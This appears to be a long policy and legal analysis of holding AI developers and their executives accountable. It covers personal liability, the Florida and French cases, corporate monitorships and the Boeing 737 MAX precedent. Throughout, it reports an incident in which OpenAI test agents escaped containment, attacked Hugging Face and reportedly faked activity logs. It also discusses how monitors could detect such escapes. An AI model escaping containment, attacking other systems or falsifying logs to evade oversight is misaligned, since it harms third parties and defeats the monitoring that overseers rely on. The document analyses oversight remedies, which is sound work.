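AI raises a problem of fairness that poor warehouse sanitation does not. In 2004 the philosopher Andreas Matthias coined the term "responsibility gap" for cases where a learning machine causes harm through behaviour its maker could neither predict nor control. He argued that society must then either ban the machine or accept that no one is responsible. Krook (2026), in *The AI Criminal Mastermind*, adds the problem of "many hands", where so many people and instructions contribute to a result that no individual is clearly to blame. With AI agents, these contributions can include the developer's settings, the user's request and messages from other agents. Krook still thinks developers should face strict-liability offences for public harms and systemic risks.

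An executive can foresee that an agent might escape without foreseeing exactly what it will do. OpenAI tested its agents in an isolated environment because they could be dangerous outside it, even if nobody expected some 700 agents to attack Hugging Face. An officer can reasonably be held responsible for whether the environment is monitored and whether a warning stops the test. Since July 2026, no officer of a frontier developer could plausibly say that escapes were unimaginable.

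The Park defence would give such an officer less protection than it seems to. An officer might claim to have been powerless because no developer knows how to make agents reliably obey, but a prosecutor could reply that the officer had the power to cancel the test. On that reasoning, officers could be criminally liable for almost any accident in an activity they had allowed, however careful they had been. A "reasonable steps" rule like the British one would be fairer. It would give a good defence to an officer who had extended the existing monitoring and acted on warnings.

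### The temptation to conceal

Personal liability gives executives a strong reason to hide a failure. In 2016 hackers stole data on 57 million Uber users and drivers while a federal agency was investigating the company's security. Uber's chief security officer, Joe Sullivan, arranged for the company to pay the hackers $100,000 and had them sign agreements that falsely said they had taken no data. In 2022 a jury convicted him of obstructing the investigation and concealing a crime, and he received three years' probation.

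Supporters of personal liability can point out that Sullivan's crime was concealing the breach, not the breach itself, so the law had given him a reason to report it. This incentive works if the penalty for hiding an incident is clearly worse than the penalty for having one. An executive who might go to prison because an AI system escaped could still decide to hide it, especially if the only evidence is in logs that her own team controls. A law for AI developers could reduce that temptation by protecting officers who report promptly from prosecution for carelessness, while keeping criminal penalties for deleting logs or lying to the authorities.

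### Who controls a training run, a test or a release

Responsibility is easiest to trace for a release, because a major launch has a public date and senior executives normally approve it. A large training run also needs their approval, because it can cost hundreds of millions of dollars and occupy much of a company's computing capacity. But engineers make many of the later choices about safeguards and pauses, and the executive who approved the budget may know little about those choices.

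Personal responsibility is hardest to assign for test environments, because a company may run many tests at once and a fairly small team can start one without asking a senior officer. OpenAI's plan to write clearer rules on who can stop and restart a run suggests that this authority was unclear before the Hugging Face attack. A prosecutor looking for the responsible officer might have had to choose among a head of security, a head of research and a chief executive, each of whom could blame the others.

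A safety statement signed by the chief executive would therefore hold the right person responsible for a release, and probably for the decision to start a large training run. It would hold the person in charge of a test environment responsible only if employees at each level below the chief executive also signed statements. If one of those signers were careless or dishonest, the chief executive could sign a false statement without committing a crime. Scrushy's jury may have believed this had happened at HealthSouth. Naming an officer responsible for test environments in advance, as British banks do for their computer systems, looks more promising.

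Some developers already have a version of this role. Anthropic created the role of Responsible Scaling Officer in 2023 to oversee its safety framework. The officer answers to the company and faces no special legal penalty if the framework fails.

### AI laws and bills with personal penalties

The American state safety laws and the EU AI Act penalize the developer but not its executives. Because SB 53 creates no crime, prosecutors could not use the responsible corporate officer doctrine to enforce it.

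An early version of SB 1047, the stricter California bill that came before SB 53, would have made developers certify their compliance under penalty of perjury. Opponents said that founders could go to prison for failing to predict what a model would do. That was an exaggeration, since perjury requires a statement that the signatory knows is false, but Senator Wiener removed the criminal penalty in August 2024. The final bill, which the governor vetoed that September, still required an annual statement signed by the chief technology officer or someone more senior.

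Britain's Online Safety Act 2023 contains personal penalties, and it applies to some chatbots. When Ofcom, the regulator, demands information from a company, it can require the company to name a senior manager responsible for answering. That manager can face up to two years in prison if the company fails to answer and the manager did not take all reasonable steps to prevent this. The offence is narrow, but it puts pressure on companies to provide evidence that the authorities depend on them for.

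Florida's attorney general has proposed a criminal law aimed at corporations, according to WLRN's *Florida AG files to block ChatGPT development and place restrictions on OpenAI* (2026). He is trying to hold an executive personally liable through a civil suit instead.

### Florida's claim against Sam Altman

Florida was the first state to sue both OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, Hindustan Times reports. The complaint names him as a defendant in nine of its ten claims. The exception is fraudulent misrepresentation, which is surprising because the state accuses him in a long part of the complaint of deceiving colleagues and directors.

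To hold Altman personally liable for a deceptive practice at OpenAI, the state generally has to show that he took part in it directly or had the authority to control it. Being chief executive is not enough by itself. The complaint therefore alleges that he personally directed ChatGPT's safety policies and chose which features went into production.

The state's most specific allegation concerns GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in May 2024. The state claims that OpenAI brought the launch forward to beat Google by a day and cut months of safety testing to a week. It says Altman personally overruled safety staff who asked for more time. If the state can prove this, it will have connected a named executive to a particular safety decision, a connection missing from the public account of the Hugging Face attack. The state would still have to prove that the decision harmed people in Florida.

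Much of this part of the complaint relies on press articles and the recollections of former employees and directors, and no court has tested it. A federal judge returned the case to state court in September 2026 (Dickerson, 2026, *Judge sends Fla. OpenAI, Altman suit back to state court*). No ruling on Altman's personal liability appears in press coverage through late October.

Even if Florida wins, Altman may not pay personally. OpenAI or its insurers might cover some of the damages, though probably not penalties for wilful misconduct. His lawyers will still have to explain who approved the launch of GPT-4o and on what evidence.

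### The French investigation of X and Grok

French prosecutors are pursuing Elon Musk under criminal law. They began investigating his social network X in January 2025 over complaints about biased algorithms, according to Reuters' *Why French prosecutors are investigating Elon Musk's X* (2026). They later added offences connected with Grok, the chatbot available on X. Grok had generated sexual images of real people without their consent and a post denying the Holocaust. Holocaust denial is a crime in France. The suspected offences now include complicity in possessing and distributing sexual images of children. Musk denied the initial accusations in 2025 and called the investigation politically motivated.

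Police searched X's Paris office in February 2026. Prosecutors then asked Musk and Linda Yaccarino, X's chief executive until July 2025, to attend voluntary interviews on April 20, but neither came. NDTV's *French Prosecutors Seek Charges Against Elon Musk's X Over Child Abuse Content* reports that prosecutors summoned them as managers of X at the time of the events.

In May, investigating judges took over the case, according to Reuters' *Paris public prosecutor opens judicial investigation into Elon Musk and X* (2026). The prosecutor asked them to place Musk, Yaccarino and three companies under formal investigation, the stage at which French judges notify suspects that there is serious evidence against them. Formal investigation is not a conviction and may not lead to a trial. If the suspects do not appear, the judges can place them under formal investigation by issuing a warrant.

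In late August, Johanna Brousse, head of the cybercrime section of the Paris prosecutor's office, was still calling for Musk to be placed under formal investigation (Noude, 2026, *Elon Musk*). No such step had become public by November 2026. The US Justice Department has reportedly declined to help the French authorities, who may therefore struggle to obtain evidence from X's American offices (Biometric Update, *French prosecutors open probe into X, xAI over deepfakes*).

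Prosecutors want to question Musk and Yaccarino because of their positions as managers, but those positions would not be enough to convict them of complicity, which in French law requires knowingly helping a crime. One possible basis for a conviction is X's decision in 2025 to replace a specialist child-protection tool with its own system. Prosecutors say that X's reports to the American child-protection centre about material connected with France then fell by 81.4 percent between June and October. Records of who approved the change, and what they knew about its effects, would matter much more than anything Grok wrote. Prosecutors have also suggested that somebody may have deliberately provoked the controversy over sexual images to raise the value of X and xAI, the company that built Grok. Evidence of this would help to show intent, but prosecutors have not published any.

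American states have so far taken a more conventional approach to the same chatbot. On November 23, 2026, Virginia and Oregon sued SpaceX, which now owns xAI, for damages, penalties and court orders under consumer protection law. Boursorama's *La Virginie et l'Oregon poursuivent SpaceX d'Elon Musk* mentions no defendant other than the company.

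## Independent monitors

Authorities usually depend on an AI developer's own account of its tests and training runs. A monitor working inside the company under a court order or settlement could examine the tests and runs directly, and might notice an unused alarm before any agent escaped. The main statistical study of monitors found that companies broke the law less often while a monitor was present, but found no clear improvement after the monitor left.

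### How a monitorship runs

The order or agreement that creates a monitorship determines what the monitor may examine and demand. *Out of Site, Out of Mind?* (Gallo, Lynch and Tomy, 2023) reports that Bristol-Myers Squibb's 2005 agreement with federal prosecutors over securities fraud let its monitor require any steps he believed necessary to comply with the agreement. Other monitors can only advise. Companies have good reason to negotiate for a narrow scope, because a monitor may find misconduct unrelated to the original case. Bristol-Myers Squibb's monitor uncovered antitrust violations, and the chief executive lost his job.

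Prosecutors once had fairly wide discretion in choosing monitors. In 2007 Chris Christie, then the federal prosecutor for New Jersey, picked his former boss John Ashcroft to monitor the medical device maker Zimmer, for fees of up to $52 million. Members of Congress objected, and in 2008 the Justice Department issued rules on selection, which its later memos have added to. The company now usually proposes several candidates and prosecutors choose one. This limits favouritism, but it also lets the company leave out anyone it expects to be difficult. Gallo and colleagues identified 57 monitors, of whom 72 percent had been prosecutors and about a quarter had been monitors before.

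The monitor writes a work plan, interviews staff, reads documents and tests the company's controls. The company must normally give the monitor access to its records and premises, but can withhold confidential communications with its lawyers. Monitors in the study had an average term of 31 months, and the median monitor had to submit three reports to prosecutors. At Bristol-Myers Squibb, senior managers could read each report only after prosecutors had reviewed it.

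If a company thinks a recommendation is too burdensome, it can usually propose an alternative, and prosecutors settle the disagreement. In 2013, a judge who had found that Apple conspired to raise e-book prices appointed a monitor, Michael Bromwich. Apple went to court to object to his bill of $138,432 for the first two weeks and his requests to interview top executives. An appeals court let him continue, on the understanding that he would assess Apple's compliance programme and not look for new violations.

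The company pays for the monitorship. Gallo and colleagues estimate the average cost, including the monitor's team, at $30 million to $50 million, or about 2 percent of net income for the companies they studied. One monitorship reportedly cost $130 million. At the revenue Axios reported in September 2026, OpenAI would take in $50 million in a little over six hours.

Ford and Hess report in *Can Corporate Monitorships Improve Corporate Compliance?* that most monitorships last between 18 and 36 months. Prosecutors can extend the agreement if the reforms are incomplete, or end it early. Once it ends, the monitor leaves, and usually nobody returns to check on the reforms.

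### Monitors chosen by courts, prosecutors and the Federal Trade Commission

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) uses outside assessors instead of monitors. Assessors do a similar job, but they visit periodically and the company has more say in choosing them.

| | Monitor appointed by a court | Monitor under a prosecution agreement | FTC assessor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who chooses | The judge, often from names the parties suggest | Prosecutors, usually from the company's candidates | The company, with FTC approval in recent orders |
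| Who reads the reports | The judge and the parties, sometimes the public | Prosecutors and the company | The FTC and the company |
| How long it lasts | As long as the order or probation | Usually 18 to 36 months | Often 20 years, with a report every two years |
| What can follow a bad report | A stricter order or a finding of contempt | A longer agreement or a prosecution | Penalties for breaching the order, or a stricter order |

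A judge can respond to what a monitor finds, as the case of the utility PG&E shows. In 2017 a court put PG&E on probation with a monitor, after a jury convicted it of safety crimes connected with a gas pipeline explosion that killed eight people. In 2018 the company's power lines started the wildfire that led to its manslaughter convictions. Judge William Alsup then added conditions about clearing trees near power lines and had the monitor's team inspect the work. More fires followed, and when probation reached its five-year legal limit in January 2022, Alsup wrote that PG&E was still a menace to California. The monitorship had grown out of gas pipeline offences, so a monitor with a wider scope from the start might have done more.

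The FTC tightened its requirements for assessing Facebook after a poor assessment. Its 2012 order required the company to hire an outside assessor every two years. The accounting firm PwC reported that Facebook's privacy controls had worked effectively from February 2015 to February 2017, although Facebook had learned in December 2015 that Cambridge Analytica had obtained its users' data. Under the 2019 order, the FTC must approve the assessor, who has to gather and test evidence independently and cannot rely mainly on what managers say. When the FTC proposed further restrictions on the company in 2023, it cited gaps that the new assessor had found. An AI developer's assessor would need the same independence from management, especially if the developer's safety framework were vague enough to make a favourable report easy.

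### What happened at companies with monitors

Gallo and colleagues collected 193 deferred and non-prosecution agreements that the Justice Department reached with listed companies from 2001 to 2019. Of these, 59 required a monitor. They also counted the companies' penalized violations of almost every kind, finding 8,820 between 2000 and 2019. About 37 percent concerned employment law and 25 percent environmental law.

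They then compared changes at the monitored companies with changes at companies that had an agreement but no monitor. Both groups risked prosecution if they broke their agreements, and they had followed similar trends beforehand, so a difference between them is more likely to come from the monitor. While the monitor was on site, the monitored companies committed 18 to 25 percent fewer violations, relative to the others. After the monitor left, the estimated difference shrank to between 3 and 10 percent, which the researchers could not distinguish from zero. They conclude that companies went back to their earlier level of violations, though a small lasting benefit is still possible.

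The paper puts the reduction at 8 to 12 violations per company, which looks too high. It seems to apply the percentages to the 46 violations the average company committed over twenty years, but the average monitor stayed for only 31 months. At the average rate, a company would commit about six violations in that time, so the monitor would prevent one or two.

Prosecutors do not assign monitors at random. They were more likely to require one when the penalty was large or the agreement also demanded changes to the board, and less likely when the company had reported itself or had more independent directors. The researchers therefore matched companies on characteristics such as size, payment and board independence and, in a separate test, on the wording of the reforms in their agreements. The estimated reduction stayed between 18 and 32 percent. The researchers also calculated that unmeasured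 differences between the companies would have to matter at least twice as much as the measured ones to explain away the result. These checks are fairly reassuring, though they cannot rule out the influence of something prosecutors noticed about a company's managers.

Recorded violations would also fall if other agencies inspected a company less because it already had a monitor. Gallo and colleagues found no statistically significant drop in inspections by the Environmental Protection Agency. But among companies the agency had ever inspected, their estimate corresponds to roughly 23 percent fewer inspections while the monitor was present. That drop is about as large as the fall in violations, and it narrowly misses the loosest conventional threshold for statistical significance. Some of the improvement in companies' environmental records could therefore reflect fewer inspections.

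Gallo and colleagues argue that monitors reduce violations by changing a company's norms, which slip back after the monitor leaves. They measured how much executives talked about ethics and compliance when answering questions on earnings calls, and found that it rose by 24 to 28 percent under a monitor. It is doubtful that norms then slip back, because the estimated increase is slightly larger after the monitor left, though less certain. What executives tell investors is also a weak guide to how their staff behave.

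Experienced monitors and longer terms were associated with lasting improvements in this measure. This gives prosecutors some reason to prefer both, but the study found no link between either one and the number of violations. The sample may have been too small to detect one.

**Innovation.** After the monitor left, companies applied for fewer patents than companies that had not had a monitor. The paper's text gives the difference as 43 patents, but the estimate in its results looks like 43 percent. The estimated value of their new patents fell by 56 percent. Both results are statistically weak, and neither fall was significant while the monitor was present. If monitors do make companies more cautious, an AI developer might also abandon useful research, though some of the caution would be welcome in a company that lets agents operate freely on test networks.

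### When a monitor is better than a larger fine

Prosecutors who impose reforms on one company act much like a regulator of that company alone. They write new duties after the crime, and the company can be penalized for breaching them even if nobody is harmed. Arlen and Kahan argue in *Corporate Governance Regulation Through Non-Prosecution* that, for most companies, it is better to announce the duties in advance and impose a heavier penalty on any company that neglected them and committed a crime. Companies know their own business better than prosecutors do, and this approach lets them choose the cheapest way to comply.

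That approach fails when managers personally gain from tolerating wrongdoing or from weak internal checks, like the executive in the earlier example whose bonus outweighs her share of any fine. In such cases, Arlen and Kahan would allow imposed reforms that give precise duties to named people or assign the checking to someone who does not share the managers' interest, such as a monitor. They see little need for reforms if the managers promptly investigated and reported the problem, or if new owners have since taken over the company.

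By this test, the public evidence does not yet make a strong case for a monitor at OpenAI. The company says that people misunderstood a warning in the Hugging Face incident, and it let outside researchers in afterwards. California alleges instead that OpenAI deliberately removed safeguards and misled the public about its controls. If the state proves that leaders neglected monitoring because it would have slowed the research they were paid to deliver, the case for a monitor becomes much stronger.

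Arlen and Kahan are less convincing when they argue that a company with a controlling shareholder seldom needs imposed reforms. Mark Zuckerberg can certainly discipline Meta's managers, but a controlling shareholder may want to take a risk whose worst consequences would fall on other people. Arlen and Kahan recognise that penalties do not work properly on a company too poor to pay them, and they would deal with that problem mainly through regulation that applies in advance. Where a model could cause a trillion dollars of damage and its developer could not pay, their reasoning supports inspecting every frontier developer before a disaster more than it supports monitoring one developer after a crime.

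### Why monitors fall short of their promise

Ford and Hess interviewed monitors, regulators and compliance consultants. They found that monitorships end up much less ambitious than the government's announcements suggest, because of a series of modest decisions about the scope of the job, who gets it and how that person works. The company mainly wants to resolve the case at the lowest cost, and the prosecutor has other cases to bring, so a monitor who takes a narrow view of the task meets little resistance from either.

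Monitors also find it hard to learn from one another. Ford and Hess trace corporate monitorship partly to the trustees whom American courts appointed to clean up unions controlled by organised crime. Those trustees issued no public reports and had little contact with each other, so each had to invent a strategy from scratch. Corporate monitors have a similar problem, because their reports rarely become public and often have large parts blacked out when they do.

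A customer of HSBC, a bank that had admitted failing to stop money laundering, asked to see its monitor's report, and in 2016 a judge ordered the release of an edited version. Prosecutors and the bank objected that publication would make employees less frank with the monitor and that criminals could exploit the weaknesses the report described. In 2017 an appeals court kept the report secret, ruling that it was not a court document that the public had a right to see.

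Those objections justify withholding details, but not hiding whether the company is making progress. After a $25 billion settlement over mortgage abuses in 2012, a monitor tested five large American banks against 29 numerical measures and published the results. A bank that made too many errors had to correct them, and further failures could bring a penalty. An AI developer's monitor could publish how many times agents escaped, how long detection took, and which recommendations the company had rejected, without explaining how the agents got out.

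Another weakness, according to Jennings (2021) in *Follow-up Enforcement*, is that companies get a lower penalty when they sign a settlement, in return for reforms that may not work. The agency can't easily take the discount back later, because it would have to detect the failure and then usually choose between ignoring it and reopening the whole case. Jennings proposes that the agency and the company first agree on an objective, and that the agency lower the penalty only for results the company can demonstrate.

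Suppose a developer could reduce its penalty by $100 million by showing, two years later, that it detects escaping agents within an hour. Spending $60 million on monitoring would raise its chance of passing from 20 to 90 percent. This would increase the expected reduction by $70 million, so the monitoring would be worth buying. If the developer had received the full reduction for promising to improve, the reduction would give it no reason to spend more than it needed to make the promise look credible.

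Choosing which result to measure is difficult. If the developer earned credit for reporting fewer escapes, it could stop looking for them. A better test would have outsiders try to get an agent past the safeguards without setting off an alarm. But a good score would not prove that the developer could handle a more capable model the following year.

### The Justice Department's policy since 2025

Federal prosecutors used monitors widely under the Obama administration. Officials cut back on them in 2018 and encouraged them again in 2021. Some well-known agreements, including Boeing's in 2021, did not require a monitor.

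The current policy began with two memos dated May 12, 2025, by Matthew Galeotti, who then led the Justice Department's Criminal Division. *Focus, Fairness, and Efficiency in the Fight Against White-Collar Crime* (2025) sets out the division's general approach, and *Memorandum on Selection of Monitors in Criminal Division Matters* (2025) covers when to impose a monitor and how to oversee one. Prosecutors should require a monitor only when necessary and keep the task "narrowly tailored", according to Foley & Lardner's *DOJ Criminal Division Updates (Part 1)* (2025). They consider how likely the crime is to recur, whether a regulator already supervises the company, and how well the company's own controls work. Morgan Lewis' *US Department of Justice Releases New Corporate Monitor Policy* (2025) highlights the new limits on costs and budgets, and regular meetings between the company, the monitor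 and prosecutors.

In March 2026 the department went further with its first corporate crime policy for all its offices, which rules out a monitor for any company that reports its own misconduct and fully cooperates, as Debevoise & Plimpton's *DOJ Announces Department-Wide Corporate Enforcement Policy* (2026) explains. The policy does not cover antitrust crimes, according to DLA Piper's *DOJ announces its first Department-wide Corporate Enforcement Policy* (2026). The Antitrust Division has its own procedure for choosing monitors or recommending them to a court, set out in Assefi's *Selection of Monitors in Antitrust Division Criminal Cases* (2025).

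Sparing companies a monitor when they report themselves gives them a reason to come forward, and by Arlen and Kahan's test their managers are less likely to be the problem. But an honest company can still be bad at containing its AI agents. A developer that promptly reported a crime involving a badly designed test environment could keep control of the repairs, with nobody from outside checking them.

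It is unclear whether OpenAI would have qualified under the policy after the July attack, even if prosecutors had found a crime, because Hugging Face had already gone to law enforcement. The policy does not bind state attorneys general, the FTC or a judge deciding a civil suit, so they are more likely than federal prosecutors to require a monitor at an AI developer.

### What a monitor at an AI developer would need to see

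A monitor who read only policies and board papers would have missed the warning signs of May 2026. To judge whether a developer contains its models, a monitor would need access to at least four things:

- **Training runs:** the plan for each large run, the tools and networks the model can reach, the results that should stop it, and the name of the person who approved it.
- **Test environments:** their network settings, the safeguards that staff have removed for the test, and whether the monitoring software is running.
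- **Internal deployments:** which unreleased models the company's staff use, what those models can change, and whether they can interfere with the systems that watch them.
- **Incident logs:** complete records of alerts and near misses, including those that staff closed without action, in copies that AI agents cannot alter.

The last condition matters because agents in the Hugging Face attack reportedly faked parts of their activity logs. A monitor also needs to talk to the engineers in private, since a log may show that somebody dismissed an alert but not why. A monitor rarely needs access to the model's weights, the numbers that encode what it has learned, and granting it would create a serious security risk.

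A monitor who is a former prosecutor can tell whether a company followed its rules but will struggle to judge whether a test network is secure. Few people can make that judgment for a frontier model, and many of them have worked for a developer, hope to, or depend on one for access to its models. A court could appoint a lawyer to lead a technical team and bar the team's members from working for any frontier developer for a year or two afterwards. The ban would make recruitment harder, but monitors' fees in other industries suggest there would be enough money to pay for such a team.

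A small team also could not read all 70,000 messages and files that OpenAI's agents exchanged, so the monitor would need AI tools to search for suspicious ones. Tools supplied by the developer might miss the same things as the developer's own monitoring.

A monitor would see training methods valuable to competitors and weaknesses that hackers could use. To protect this information, the team could work on the company's premises, as the researchers from METR and Redwood Research did at OpenAI, and take no technical files away. Unlike those researchers, a monitor could have a court order that let it, rather than the company, choose which period to investigate, and let the judge rule on disputed redactions.

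Three reports in 31 months is about one every ten months, which is far too slow for an incident that unfolds within weeks. A monitor could have prevented the attack on Hugging Face only if they had seen alerts as they arrived and had somebody to call. The order would need to name an officer who must respond within hours, and an authority the monitor can contact if that officer does nothing.

It is harder to say whether the monitor should be able to stop a test. If it could, the company would be unable to ignore a warning, but the company could also treat the monitor's silence as permission and blame the monitor for any accident. One compromise would let the monitor pause a test until a named officer gives written reasons for restarting it. The company would remain responsible, and there would be a record of who decided what.

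### The nearest arrangements at AI companies

Some of OpenAI's existing obligations resemble parts of a monitorship. In October 2025 it made commitments to the attorneys general of California and Delaware, who in return did not oppose its corporate restructuring. Delaware's statement says that the safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation can require fixes and stop a model's release, even when the company's own risk thresholds would allow the release. The committee's chair may attend board meetings of OpenAI Group but cannot be one of its directors. The Delaware attorney general also receives advance notice of significant governance changes.

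Embedded evaluators would work more directly inside the companies. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for developers to admit outside evaluators, and Anthropic committed to doing so. OpenAI's Sam Altman pledged to match that commitment, according to the news agency ANI. Later that month, six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The Associated Press reports that it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. The accord has no legal force, though President Trump called it morally binding.

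| Arrangement | Who appoints the outsider | Who reads the reports | What follows a bad report |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's 2025 commitments | Nobody outside OpenAI; the Foundation chooses the committee | The committee; the attorneys general have no routine right to its safety reports in the published terms | The committee can stop a release; a state could sue over a broken commitment |
| Embedded evaluators (2026 pledges) | The developer, unless it agrees to let somebody else choose | Whoever the developer's terms allow | No automatic legal consequence |
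| Auditor under the White House Accord | Presumably the company | Presumably the company's board committee | No penalty under the accord |
| Monitor appointed by a court | The judge | The judge and the parties | A stricter order or a finding of contempt |

OpenAI's committee has the strongest power of the three existing arrangements, but the published commitments describe it as a power over releases. An internal test can go wrong long before anyone proposes a release. Embedded evaluators could fill that gap if they could choose what to examine and publish their findings. A developer that invited them in and then restricted their access would face some embarrassment, which might deter it while the public is paying attention.

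The accord's auditor resembles an FTC assessor, but has no agency like the FTC behind it to enforce compliance. Illinois, by contrast, will require audits from 2028 under a law the state can enforce. Voluntary promises can also have some indirect legal force, because a company that falsely claims in public to have independent oversight may be liable for deception. A state would still need to find out what the company had allowed the auditor to see.

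### Whether any pending suit asks for a monitor

None of the main suits against OpenAI has been publicly reported to ask explicitly for a monitor. But California's complaint asks for "other equitable relief", under which a judge could appoint a monitor to check compliance with an injunction. If the nonprofit LASST wins the order it wants, someone would also have to verify that OpenAI obeyed it.

Florida has come closest to placing an AI company under an independent monitor. It has requested a temporary injunction that would stop OpenAI from developing new models without independent guardrails, but reports of the request do not explain who would approve the guardrails or inspect them afterwards. The state's attorney general has also proposed a criminal law that would let courts impose monitors on AI companies.

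A settlement could produce a monitor sooner. The state attorneys general who negotiated the 2012 mortgage settlement obtained one without a trial, and California could ask OpenAI to accept one. The two sides would then have to agree on whether the monitor could read a test's logs while the test was still running.

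## Boeing: three kinds of sanction applied to one company

Boeing has gone through a shareholder suit, a prosecution and a dispute over a monitor because of the same product, the 737 MAX. No AI developer has yet faced all three over one product. After two 737 MAX aircraft crashed, prosecutors charged the company and shareholders sued its directors. By 2022 Boeing had settled both cases and promised reforms. In January 2024 a panel blew off another 737 MAX in flight. Prosecutors reopened their case and sought a monitor, and shareholders sued again.

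### The crashes and the 2021 agreement

Lion Air Flight 610 crashed off Indonesia on October 29, 2018, killing all 189 people on board. Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302 crashed on March 10, 2019, killing 157. In both cases, a faulty sensor set off MCAS, software that could push the aircraft's nose down without pilot input. Boeing had made MCAS more powerful during development. According to the Fifth Circuit's *In re Naoise Connolly Ryan* (2026), prosecutors alleged that two employees intentionally misled the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates American aviation, about the changes. Boeing accepted responsibility for their conduct.

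Boeing negotiated four main deals over the crashes and their aftermath, one of which a judge rejected.

| Date | Deal | Money | Who would check the reforms |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2021 | Deferred prosecution agreement | $243.6 million penalty, $1.77 billion for airlines, $500 million for victims' families | Boeing reported to prosecutors on its own progress |
| November 2021 | Settlement of the first oversight suit | $237.5 million, paid to Boeing | Mainly the board's safety committee |
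| July 2024 | Guilty plea, which a judge rejected | $243.6 million penalty, at least $455 million for compliance and safety | An independent monitor for three years |
| May 2025 | Non-prosecution agreement | $243.6 million penalty, $444.5 million for families, at least $455 million for compliance and safety | A compliance consultant for two years |

The penalty was less than a tenth of the $2.5 billion in the 2021 agreement. Boeing also had to improve its programme for preventing fraud, but no independent monitor would test whether the programme worked. PubKGroup reports that prosecutors did not require a monitor because they blamed specific individuals and thought the misconduct was not pervasive.

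### The test pilot

Prosecutors charged one person over the deception, Mark Forkner, Boeing's former chief technical pilot for the 737 MAX. A grand jury indicted him for fraud in October 2021. In March 2022, a trial jury acquitted him (One Mile at a Time, *Boeing Avoids 737 MAX Crash Prosecution & "Felon" Label*). Prosecutors had a 2016 message in which Forkner said he had lied to regulators "unknowingly". His lawyers argued that Boeing's engineers had not told him how far they had expanded MCAS, and that he was a scapegoat.

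Boeing could settle by paying and admitting what its employees had done. Forkner faced prison, so he had a strong reason to make prosecutors prove what he knew. As a result, Boeing has admitted to a conspiracy, but no individual has been convicted of it.

Dennis Muilenburg, the chief executive at the time of the crashes, lost his job in December 2019 but left with stock and pension benefits worth about $62 million. In 2022, without admitting wrongdoing, he paid $1 million to settle a civil claim by the Securities and Exchange Commission that he had misled investors about the aircraft's safety.

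### Why the first oversight suit survived

Vice Chancellor Morgan Zurn of the Delaware Court of Chancery let the shareholders' claim of failed oversight proceed in *In re The Boeing Company Derivative Litigation* (2021). She treated aircraft safety as critical to Boeing's business. Taking the allegations as true, she found that no board committee was directly responsible for safety and that staff complaints about it had no way of reaching the directors. The board also did not discuss safety regularly until after the second crash, according to Exame's *O caso Boeing 737 MAX levou conselheiros aos tribunais* (2026). Most directors therefore faced a substantial likelihood of liability.

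The insurers paid the $237.5 million settlement, which Exame describes as the largest in Delaware over failed oversight. Boeing also agreed to keep at least three directors with relevant expertise, appoint a safety ombudsman for five years, and have its chief aerospace safety officer report to a board committee.

The settlement also covered the Aerospace Safety Committee and the separation of the chair and chief executive roles. But Boeing had announced the committee in September 2019 and separated the roles that October, nearly two years before Zurn's ruling. The crashes, and the investigations and public anger that followed, are a more likely cause of both changes. The suit may deserve more credit for making them binding and for adding the expertise and reporting requirements.

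### The missing bolts

On January 5, 2024, a door plug, which fills an unused exit, blew off an Alaska Airlines 737-9 MAX at about 15,000 feet. Eight people had minor injuries, and the pilots landed safely. The 2021 criminal agreement had two days left to run, according to *A Fifth Circuit Bait-and-Switch to Ignore Crime Victims' Rights* (2026), a Volokh Conspiracy post by the lawyer for some of the victims' families.

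*In re The Boeing Co. Derivative Litigation* (Zurn, 2026) summarises the findings of the National Transportation Safety Board's investigation. A supplier, Spirit AeroSystems, had delivered the fuselage with defective rivets. To repair them, staff at Boeing's factory in Renton, Washington, opened the door plug by removing the four bolts that held it in place. Nobody working on the job that day had experience with door plugs. The staff closed the plug without putting the bolts back, made no record of the removal, and did not do a quality inspection.

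The FAA grounded 171 aircraft and capped Boeing's 737 MAX production at 38 a month. By March it had finished a special audit that identified 97 alleged breaches of its rules, including quality control failures at both Boeing and Spirit.

After the crashes, Congress ordered an expert panel, which began work before the blowout. In February 2024 the panel reported a "disconnect" between senior managers and other staff over safety culture, and said that many employees did not understand the company's new safety procedures.

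### How prosecutors found a breach

The Justice Department investigated the blowout and declared in May 2024 that Boeing had breached the 2021 agreement. The US Department of Justice's *Non-Prosecution Agreement* (2025) explains why, though it presents the findings as the department's view, not as admissions by Boeing. The department credited Boeing with considerable improvements, particularly in how it communicates with regulators, but concluded that the company had not properly extended its anti-fraud programme to its factories.

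Factory records matter to a fraud case because Boeing has to certify to the FAA that each new aircraft matches the approved design and is safe to fly. The employee who signs the certification relies on records of how workers built the aircraft. If those records omit the removal of a part, the employee can unknowingly sign a false statement.

Between 2021 and 2023, Boeing found in its own risk assessments that doing work out of sequence could lead it to deliver an unsafe aircraft. The department says senior executives still cared more about moving aircraft through the factory than about reducing such work. The compliance staff responsible for preventing fraud took no part in the assessments.

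The department declared the breach more than three years after Boeing signed the agreement, and only after an accident. A monitor who examined factory records might have found the gap earlier.

### The monitor who was never appointed

The July 2024 plea deal would have given Boeing a conviction and a monitor. Manufacturing Dive reports that Boeing's communications with the monitor would not have been legally privileged, making it harder for the company to withhold information from prosecutors.

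Judge Reed O'Connor rejected the deal on December 5, 2024. He objected that diversity policies could make race a factor in choosing the monitor (OPB, 2025) and that the deal gave the court too small a role in the process. He also wrote that it was unclear what Boeing had done to breach the earlier agreement.

Judge O'Connor rejected the plea deal but had no power to rewrite it. Boeing and the department's new leadership then negotiated a non-prosecution agreement, with a consultant in place of the monitor. O'Connor's decision was only one reason for the change. On May 12, 2025, eleven days before it announced the Boeing deal, the department told its prosecutors to use monitors more sparingly.

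Like a monitor, the consultant must report to prosecutors. But O'Connor criticised letting Boeing hire "a consultant of its own choosing" (The Volokh Conspiracy, 2025). The Texas Lawbook reports that he also called the department's fear of losing at trial "unserious", because Boeing had already admitted every element of the crime. He still dismissed the charge on November 6, 2025. He found no bad faith by prosecutors and thought he could not block the dismissal merely because he disagreed with them about the public interest.

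Thirty-one families asked the Fifth Circuit to revive the case. Boeing's lawyer answered that more than 60 families had supported the deal, according to Yamat's *Families of plane crash victims ask US appeals court*. The court ruled against the 31 families in March 2026. It held that prosecutors had consulted them adequately about the 2025 agreement and that it had no power to review the decision to dismiss the charge. It would not consider their challenge to the 2021 agreement, because that agreement was no longer in force after Boeing breached it. The court refused a rehearing in May, according to the US Department of Justice's *United States v. The Boeing Company*.

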